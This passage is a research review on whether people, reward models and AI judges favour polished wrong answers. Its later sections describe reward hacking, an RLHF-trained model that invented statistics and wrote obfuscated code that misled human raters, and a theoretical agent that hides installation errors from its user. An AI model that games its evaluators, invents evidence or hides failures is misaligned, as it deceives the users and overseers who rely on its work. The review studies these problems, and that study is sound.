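People might be more forgiving of errors on hard tasks, and so accept more wrong answers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea at Microsoft Research in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex ones with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, and for each participant these fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. If their bid won and the tool drew the right diagram, they earned 50 cents. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

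People bid an average of 27 cents for the tool after seeing it make one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. That difference was not significant, although Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more.

This makes forgiveness a less likely reason why people in the survey by Zhou and colleagues did not reject more answers to harder questions. They had to find the errors themselves, whereas here the interface showed the intended diagram and the result, then summarised how often the tool had failed. A wrong diagram is also much easier to spot than a false claim in a paragraph, so the experiment tested how people react to errors, not how well they detect them.

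Even visible errors may have had less influence than they should. A person who expected a 90% success rate and didn't mind risk should have bid 45 cents, while one who expected 50% should have bid 25. Anthis and colleagues observed a drop of 6 cents instead of 20. However, participants had to write their own prompts in the second part, so doubts about their skill may have kept bids low whatever they thought of the tool.

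### Polished work in real conversations

Studies of real use can show whether people question what AI gives them. Two of these studies use "fluency" to mean the user's skill with AI rather than how smoothly a text reads, so this section uses "skill" instead.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. In those conversations, users gave more instructions at the start than in other conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

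Users may have checked less because the work looked finished. Anthropic also suggests that accuracy may matter less for something like a page design, or that people tested the work elsewhere. A programmer, for example, can check code by running it, and that check wouldn't appear in the conversation with Claude. The figures show a modest drop in visible checking but can't show whether users accepted more errors.

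In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. One type of failure, which Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", is a wrong answer that the AI states with certainty and the user accepts.

A user can notice a failure that is invisible in the record. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. In the most common type of invisible failure, the user left without a resolution, and many of those users may have left because they saw that the answer was bad.

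To update the results, Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell considerably, but most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. No user read these new answers, so the result provides little evidence of whether people would notice the failures.

### Skilled users and visible failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026), the same researchers, Potts and Sudhof, compared users with different levels of skill. Their main analysis used about 21,000 conversations from 2023 to 2025. Failures occurred in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, compared with 12% of the least skilled users'. The skilled users also took on much more complex tasks.

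Completely invisible failures made up 22.1% of failures among the most skilled users and 85.6% among the least skilled. As a share of all conversations, which is a fairer comparison, they made up about 14% and 21%. The most skilled users therefore had more failures overall but fewer that passed without comment.

Part of this result follows from how the study measured skill. An AI model judged each user's skill from the conversation, partly by whether the user questioned and refined the answers. So a user who complains about an error both looks more skilled and makes the failure visible. The comparison can't show that teaching people to push back would help them find more errors.

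In a statistical model that controlled for skill and conversation length, failures on more complex tasks were less likely to be visible. This fits the idea that errors are harder to notice on hard tasks, but an AI model assessed both the complexity and the failures, and users may have had other reasons to stay silent.

### What expertise, time and tools change

Skill with a chatbot is also different from knowledge of the subject. Potts and Sudhof did not measure subject knowledge, and a doctor who seldom uses AI might catch a dangerous dose that an experienced user would miss. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers with people they called experts, but these were the researchers themselves, who took particular care over the task. They may have detected errors better because they knew more, tried harder or spent more time.

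People can add little to a model's answer when they don't know the subject, as the multiple-choice questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues show. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation before giving their own answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions, so they would have done slightly better by never disagreeing. When the model's wording matched its internal confidence, they could tell that an answer was doubtful, but their own answers didn't become more accurate because they didn't know the right one.

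Giving raters a way to check an answer is not always enough, either. Martindale and Carpuat gave readers a human translation, and Mao and colleagues showed them the original text. Readers in both experiments could have found what was missing or wrong, but their ratings often did not reflect those errors. Rathi and colleagues let participants say they would look up an answer, but about two thirds of the time a confident opening led them not to.

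A tool probably helps most when it makes answers as easy to check as the anagrams in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Mao and colleagues suggest that translation software could mark omissions and simplifications so readers don't have to search for them. Their experiment didn't test this, and if the software missed an omission, readers could have false confidence in the unmarked text.

None of these experiments compared the same raters with more and less time. Extra time should help a pharmacist who can look up each dose in an AI answer, or a mathematician who can check each step of a proof. A patient without that knowledge may be able to do little more than reread the answer. Repetition makes statements easier to believe, so rereading could increase her trust in a wrong answer.

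## Do reward models and AI judges reward polish over correctness?

Developers need far more ratings than people have time to give, so they use reward models and AI judges for much of the scoring. When one of these evaluators prefers a polished wrong answer, it may be biased toward the style, or it may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones even when both have the same style. An experiment has to vary style and correctness separately to show which fault was responsible.

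### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model reads a question and an answer and produces one number, the reward. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each with a record of which answer people preferred. Most developers turn rewards into predicted preferences with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

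This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, with the rewards of the two answers in place of ability and difficulty. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. Here it would be 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, so the model learns to use any feature that helps predict people's choices, whether or not it is related to correctness.

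Length is one such feature. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier work in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If the figure is 60% and a reward model's only input is length, its best prediction is a 60% chance that the longer answer is preferred. By the formula, this requires giving the longer answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

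Now suppose a better reward model keeps this length bonus but also partly detects correctness. Being right adds 1.5 to the reward on an easy question, but only 0.2 on a hard one, where the error is less obvious. If the wrong answer is longer, the right answer still scores 1.09 higher on the easy question, and the model gives it a 75% chance of being preferred. On the hard question, the right answer scores 0.21 lower, and its chance falls to 45%. The length bonus is the same in both cases, but on the hard question it outweighs the reward for correctness.

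Part of the bonus may be justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. But the earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found that reward models turn the mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and reward.

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The first answer correctly said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The second was identical except that it said "entanglement", a different phenomenon. The third repeated this mistake and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer had a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a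 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one. The wrong word lowered the score by only 0.01, while the empty extra clause raised it by 0.19.

### Nine pairings in RM-Bench

To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, a test of 1,327 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For mathematics and programming, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer each question several times, then kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed it. For general knowledge, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results.

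These answers were detailed and used Markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. GPT-4o then made two plainer versions of each, one without the formatting and one cut to a short summary. Each question has three right answers and three wrong ones, which make nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. Liu and colleagues took their style features, length and formatting, from the style-adjusted rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between AI answers.

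| | Wrong answer is concise | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer is detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer is detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model scores a point when it gives the right answer the higher reward, so guessing would get 50%. In RM-Bench, "Hard" means that style favors the wrong answer. The questions themselves are no harder, because the same ones appear in all nine pairings. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures style bias, while Normal accuracy shows how well the model judges when style favors neither answer.

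The measure of bias doesn't fully isolate style. The concise general-knowledge answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so the detailed answers add content as well as style. The correctness of a short summary might also be harder for a reward model to verify.

In a 2024 test of nearly 40 reward models, the best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where the wrong solution was longer or better formatted than the right one. On Hard comparisons, it preferred the right solution only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

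SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues also tested as a reward model, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it tended to favour the plainer answer instead. A high Hard score can therefore come from a bias towards plainer answers, and it means little without the Easy score.

### What debiasing gained and cost

The average of the three scores can rise even as a reward model becomes more biased. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. On the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the change raised the RM-Bench average from 58.0% to 59.8%. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0% and Easy accuracy from 79.1% to 92.2%, but Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The paper's best model overall, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 43.0% on Hard, slightly below the 2024 leader.

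In work from September 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They started with a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 preference pairs. For each pair, they estimated how giving it more weight in training would affect the model's performance on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then chose weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. Then they trained the model again.

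| RM-Bench area | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90.5% and 65.5% | 73.2% and 74.3% | 29.9% and 65.9% |
| Programming | 73.0% and 73.2% | 52.2% and 52.9% | 29.1% and 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% and 77.3% | 60.6% and 58.4% | 21.4% and 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% and 92.8% | 98.6% and 99.4% | 96.9% and 99.8% |
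| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% and 52.2% | 92.2% and 75.4% | 74.9% and 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% and 73.6% | 70.6% and 69.1% | 42.4% and 56.6% |

In general knowledge, the problem was mostly style bias, and the new weights removed nearly all of it. Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal, and Normal accuracy hardly changed.

The model had both faults on programming. It was a weak judge, close to guessing even when the right and wrong programs had the same style, and its Hard accuracy of 29% shows a strong style bias as well. Removing the bias alone should have raised Hard accuracy to about 50%, but the new weights had almost no effect. The model also had both faults on mathematics, where the new weights reduced the bias without making the model a better judge.

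The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. These requests should get a full reply, but a model that has learned to mark down long answers will often choose a short refusal instead. Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to a small group of training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal, and a further experiment confirmed the cause.

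On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. A second set of weights, with separate targets for each area, raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points, but lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points. The RM-Bench gains also result partly from the study's design, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result.

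A cruder correction, weighting the pairs by length alone, did worse. The model ended up more accurate on Hard than on Easy and lost much more on RewardBench 2. A rival method, SteerRM, needs no new training. It suppresses features inside the reward model that respond to Markdown, and its largest gain on Hard in the main tests was 10.3 points. Other developers focused on the data instead, selecting 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting models as the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

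### Do AI judges keep fluency and correctness apart?

A developer can ask an AI judge to score how well a text reads and whether it is correct separately. This helps only if the judge bases each score on the quality it is meant to measure.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 rate news summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance, and consistency with the source article. Most pairs of its scores were much more strongly correlated than the same pairs of scores from human experts. Its score for one quality sometimes matched human ratings of a different quality better than human ratings of the same quality. The researchers read GPT-3.5's explanations and found that it considered other qualities when asked to assess only one.

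Hu and colleagues then damaged good texts in 18 ways, each meant to harm only one quality. One text summarised a conversation in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and will phone Brian about it. Wrong verb forms ("Josh want to buying a tablet") should lower the fluency score but not the score for factual agreement. Changing the ending so that Josh will not phone Brian should do the reverse. They report that even GPT-4 confused the qualities. Both GPT models are now old. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues made a similar mistake when they marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

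Reward models with several outputs can have the same problem. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, and Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the RM-Bench answers. The correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a developer relying on them would often have been misled.

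### When the judge can't solve the problem

An evaluator that can't solve a problem has no answer of its own to compare with the ones it is judging, so it has to look for other signs of quality. JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests evaluators on difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, chosen so that which answer is better is a matter of fact rather than taste.

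The two best models that Miao and colleagues trained each scored 66.0% on it. Answering a third of the questions correctly and guessing at random between two answers on the rest would give about the same score. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 80.4% in mathematics but 58.4% on knowledge questions. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 leader on RM-Bench, scored exactly 50% in programming.

These scores show that small reward models judge hard items poorly when they have no reference answer. They don't measure style bias, because JudgeBench does not present the same answer in several styles. A leading chatbot can solve more of the problems itself and may judge answers to them much better.

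Having a reference answer did not make the AI grader reliable in the Polish legal exam, though it should help a judge that can't solve the problem. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the three judgments that the models had written, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table compares its marks with the official committee's, out of 90 for substance and 10 for language.

| Author of the judgment | Committee: substance, language and total | GPT-4o: substance, language and total |
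|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30, 7 and 37 | 80, 8 and 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23, 7 and 30 | 82, 8 and 90 |
| Bielik | 5, 3 and 8 | 77, 8 and 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28.

Karp and colleagues conclude that the AI grader, GPT-4o, overvalued style and length. That fits GPT-4.1's judgment, which at first looked authentic even to the committee, but not Bielik's, which the committee found too terse to understand. If polish had driven the marks, Bielik's judgment should have scored far below the other two, but GPT-4o gave it only three points less than GPT-4.1's. General leniency and a failure to check the law explain the marks better than style bias does. The comparison covers only three judgments and one AI grader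 from 2024. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made its marks harsher.

### Judging research proposals

Some tasks have no reference answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. One proposal would measure whether an AI system gets better at evading its monitors if it can observe details such as delays in their responses.

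Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. When researchers felt strongly confident in a judgment after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

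For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's ranking an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the ranking in 60% of pairs when it used the most reasoning and 48% when it used little. All the other models were within the range expected from guessing, about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs.

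One model wrote all the proposals, so they probably differ little in polish, and the result is mainly evidence of weak judging. Baig and colleagues did find biases, but these had little to do with fluency. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, although they had been instructed not to focus on this. When the question was removed, their accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The models may have relied on a proposal's fit to the question because it is easier to judge than whether the research is worth doing.

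The 77% measures agreement among researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas that excited reviewers most tended to disappoint once someone carried them out, so a model could disagree with the TASTE labels and be right. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

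### Do several judges correct one another?

A majority vote among several judges can cancel random errors, but it reinforces a bias that the judges share. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote adds nothing. If three judges with independent errors are each right only 30% of the time, which was roughly the accuracy of the best reward model of 2024 on Hard pairs in mathematics, the majority is right 22% of the time.

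*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap on 5,003 items with human labels. Each item asked whether or how well a text met one criterion, and the texts ranged from chemistry answers to essays by language learners. The judges were three fast, cheap language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two classifiers (Jev and Perplexity's Decider). The classifiers return a probability for each permitted verdict and no explanation.

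Although the two kinds of judge work very differently, they often made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a two-stage system in which a classifier passed its least certain cases to a language model. Even when the cut-off was chosen using the human labels, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same three companies also made the same errors.

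Some of these shared errors may come from different marking habits. On most sets with graded scales, Jev and the language models gave lower scores than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. For the learner essays, nearly half of the human labels fell halfway between two levels. The researchers rounded these up, so a judge that chose the lower level would have been counted as wrong.

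The experiment also didn't vary style, so it can't show whether polish caused the shared errors. Polish could have played a part on one set of answers to everyday questions, where a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68.1% of the human labels. No judge's score differed significantly from that, so a judge could have reached its score just by recognising ChatGPT's style.

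Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which panels of smaller judges from different companies reduced bias. They also cite a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, adding another judge to a panel may help less.

### Would a person catch what AI judges miss?

A human judge would add more to a panel if people and AI judges struggled with different items. Cong, Hahn and colleagues looked for such differences in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026). Eight people and 17 open models had each rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency.

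The researchers used an extended Rasch model, which predicts each rating from estimates of how good the summary is, how strict the rater is and how hard it is to get a high score for the quality being rated. An item (one summary rated for one quality) counted as hard for people if it was in the half of items where their ratings were furthest from the predictions. The researchers classified items for the AI judges in the same way.

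| Quality | Items hard for people | Items hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Items that were hard for people were only slightly more likely to be hard for AI judges, with a correlation of 0.145. Of all the items, 23.3% were easy for people but hard for the AI judges, close to the 25% expected if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. People and AI judges agreed more about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37. An AI judge can therefore rank texts somewhat as people do and still be unreliable on items that people find easy.

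The AI judges had the most trouble with consistency, the quality closest to correctness, and no more trouble with fluency than people did. Judges that are weak at assessing content would produce this pattern. But an item counted as hard when its ratings were erratic, whether or not they were wrong, so a summary that all 17 models misjudged in the same way could have counted as easy. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot is likely to have, and the texts were all short news summaries.

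Cong and colleagues suggest sending people the items that are easy for humans but hard for AI judges. To find these items in advance, they trained a simple program on features like the article's length and the number of digits and negations in the text. Given one such item and one other, the program would correctly pick out the first kind 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer who relied on it would still leave many of these items to the AI judges.

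## Does training on ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

Using a biased judge only to grade finished answers doesn't change those answers. But RLHF trains the model on the scores, so whatever raises them becomes more common, including faults the reward model can't detect. This doesn't by itself make wrong answers more convincing to people, because a wrong answer can get a high score from the reward model and still look bad to a human reader.

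### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

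They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers, like the rater in the selection model, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

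Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The constant α sets how quickly the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement fades. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n.

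| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model scored higher before optimisation and gained less from it, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for a smaller model.

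The gold model is another reward model and may have its own biases, so a falling gold score does not prove that answers became less correct. No one read the answers to see whether they had become more convincing, either. Other cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving the goal behind it, would have been easy to notice. In a 2017 case, a model trained on an automatic summary score wrote barely readable summaries.

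### The experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could lead language models to fool people, not only reward models. The study used two small models, one for reading and one for programming.

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, a test based on texts of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of answers and arguments in this task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena.

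The programming problems came from APPS, which counts a program as correct only if it passes every test (34 on average). Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Because these people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different raters' verdicts.

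The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for judging answers correctly, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
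|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases of 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

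In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all of the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs, because approving more right ones would have reduced the error rate. In reading, with the task-specific reward model, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0, so raters must also have rejected more right answers. The final error rate there was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

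Careless rating doesn't explain the result. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, became less accurate.

On the reading task, the trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In one example after training, it invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

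The programs became more convincing without becoming easier to read. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. A rise in false positives therefore doesn't always mean that people fell for fluent writing.

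Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had been almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the programs in this study.

### Were the questions answerable?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the code cut each QuALITY text to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

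The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument itself. They didn't receive the text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the language model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

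They then gave both models the full text. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also asked it to reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original setup prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about people, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the model with the task-specific reward model, though that reward model lacked the same information.

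They also did not retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but again left out the text missing from the original training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as it had when they repeated the original training. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the answers, but it can't fully explain the earlier fall. Nobody showed this run's arguments to people, so the arguments could still have become more persuasive while accuracy stayed flat.

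### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that a person with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier experiments had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. They said many companies may still have to shorten texts during training, even if the leading laboratories don't. They also hadn't told the models to deceive anyone or trained them on examples of deception.

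Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also complain that the original paper never mentions the limits. That is not quite fair, since the paper's appendix lists what the reward models received, and the text isn't on the list. But the list doesn't show that the language model saw only a small part of each text.

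It is reasonable to study an evaluator with no access to the facts, but it is a poor stand-in for the human raters in this experiment, who had three minutes with the text. The reading results don't support the original paper's claim that misleading answers emerge from standard training, because a developer would normally make sure that most training questions could be answered.

The human ratings are still valid measurements of these particular models. People accepted more of the models' wrong answers after training, even though the readers could consult the text and the programmers could run the code. The critique also affects the programming result less, although the reward in that experiment was narrow. A model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests can be expected to write programs that pass easy tests, and the raters tended to write easy tests.

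Together, the two studies suggest how difficulty might matter. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training improved accuracy. When neither had the necessary information, training could still make the arguments sound better. In the selection model, this corresponds to s, the evaluator's ability to tell whether an answer is correct, being close to zero. A hard question may also leave a model and its evaluator without what they need to judge an answer, but a question with the necessary text removed is impossible to answer, not just hard. Neither team compared easy and hard questions, so the link to difficulty is an inference.

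### What happens when the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the point more general in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, with a theory of feedback from evaluators who see only some of what a model has done and have to guess the rest. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the user, who sees only a log.

The following numbers are invented. An installation has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 7 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure and a 70% chance that the agent skipped the installation. She therefore values an empty log at 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 0 = −1.8.

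| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.8 |

Training on the user's ratings would favour hiding errors, even though showing them is better for her. Her ratings would favour showing errors only if she were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

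Lang and colleagues define two errors that an evaluator can make about a piece of work:

overestimation = apparent value − true value, or 0 if this is negative

underestimation = true value − apparent value, or 0 if this is negative

The apparent value minus the true value always equals overestimation minus underestimation. If the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then moving from the truly best to the best-looking raises the average apparent value and lowers the average true value. The difference between them grows, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation" and the fall in underestimation "overjustification". Deceptive inflation doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

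When answers are either right or wrong and raters either accept or reject them, average overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Wen and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted.

Overjustification is a less obvious problem because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets her adviser for one hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, her adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan. A chatbot that pads a correct answer with evidence of its thoroughness could similarly impress a rater while being less useful.

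The proof applies to the behaviour that looks best after unlimited feedback, and it assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness. It doesn't show how large the effect will be in a real chatbot, or whether ordinary training goes far enough to produce it. The problem also disappears in a case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, where the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the model behaves, because she can then estimate how often an empty log hides a failure.

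Lang and colleagues also tested a possible remedy with a simulated evaluator. In four versions of the software examples, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best behaviour. A version that took account of what the evaluator couldn't see found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. To use this remedy with real people, developers would first have to work out what each rater believes about what she can't see.

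### Training for a warmer style

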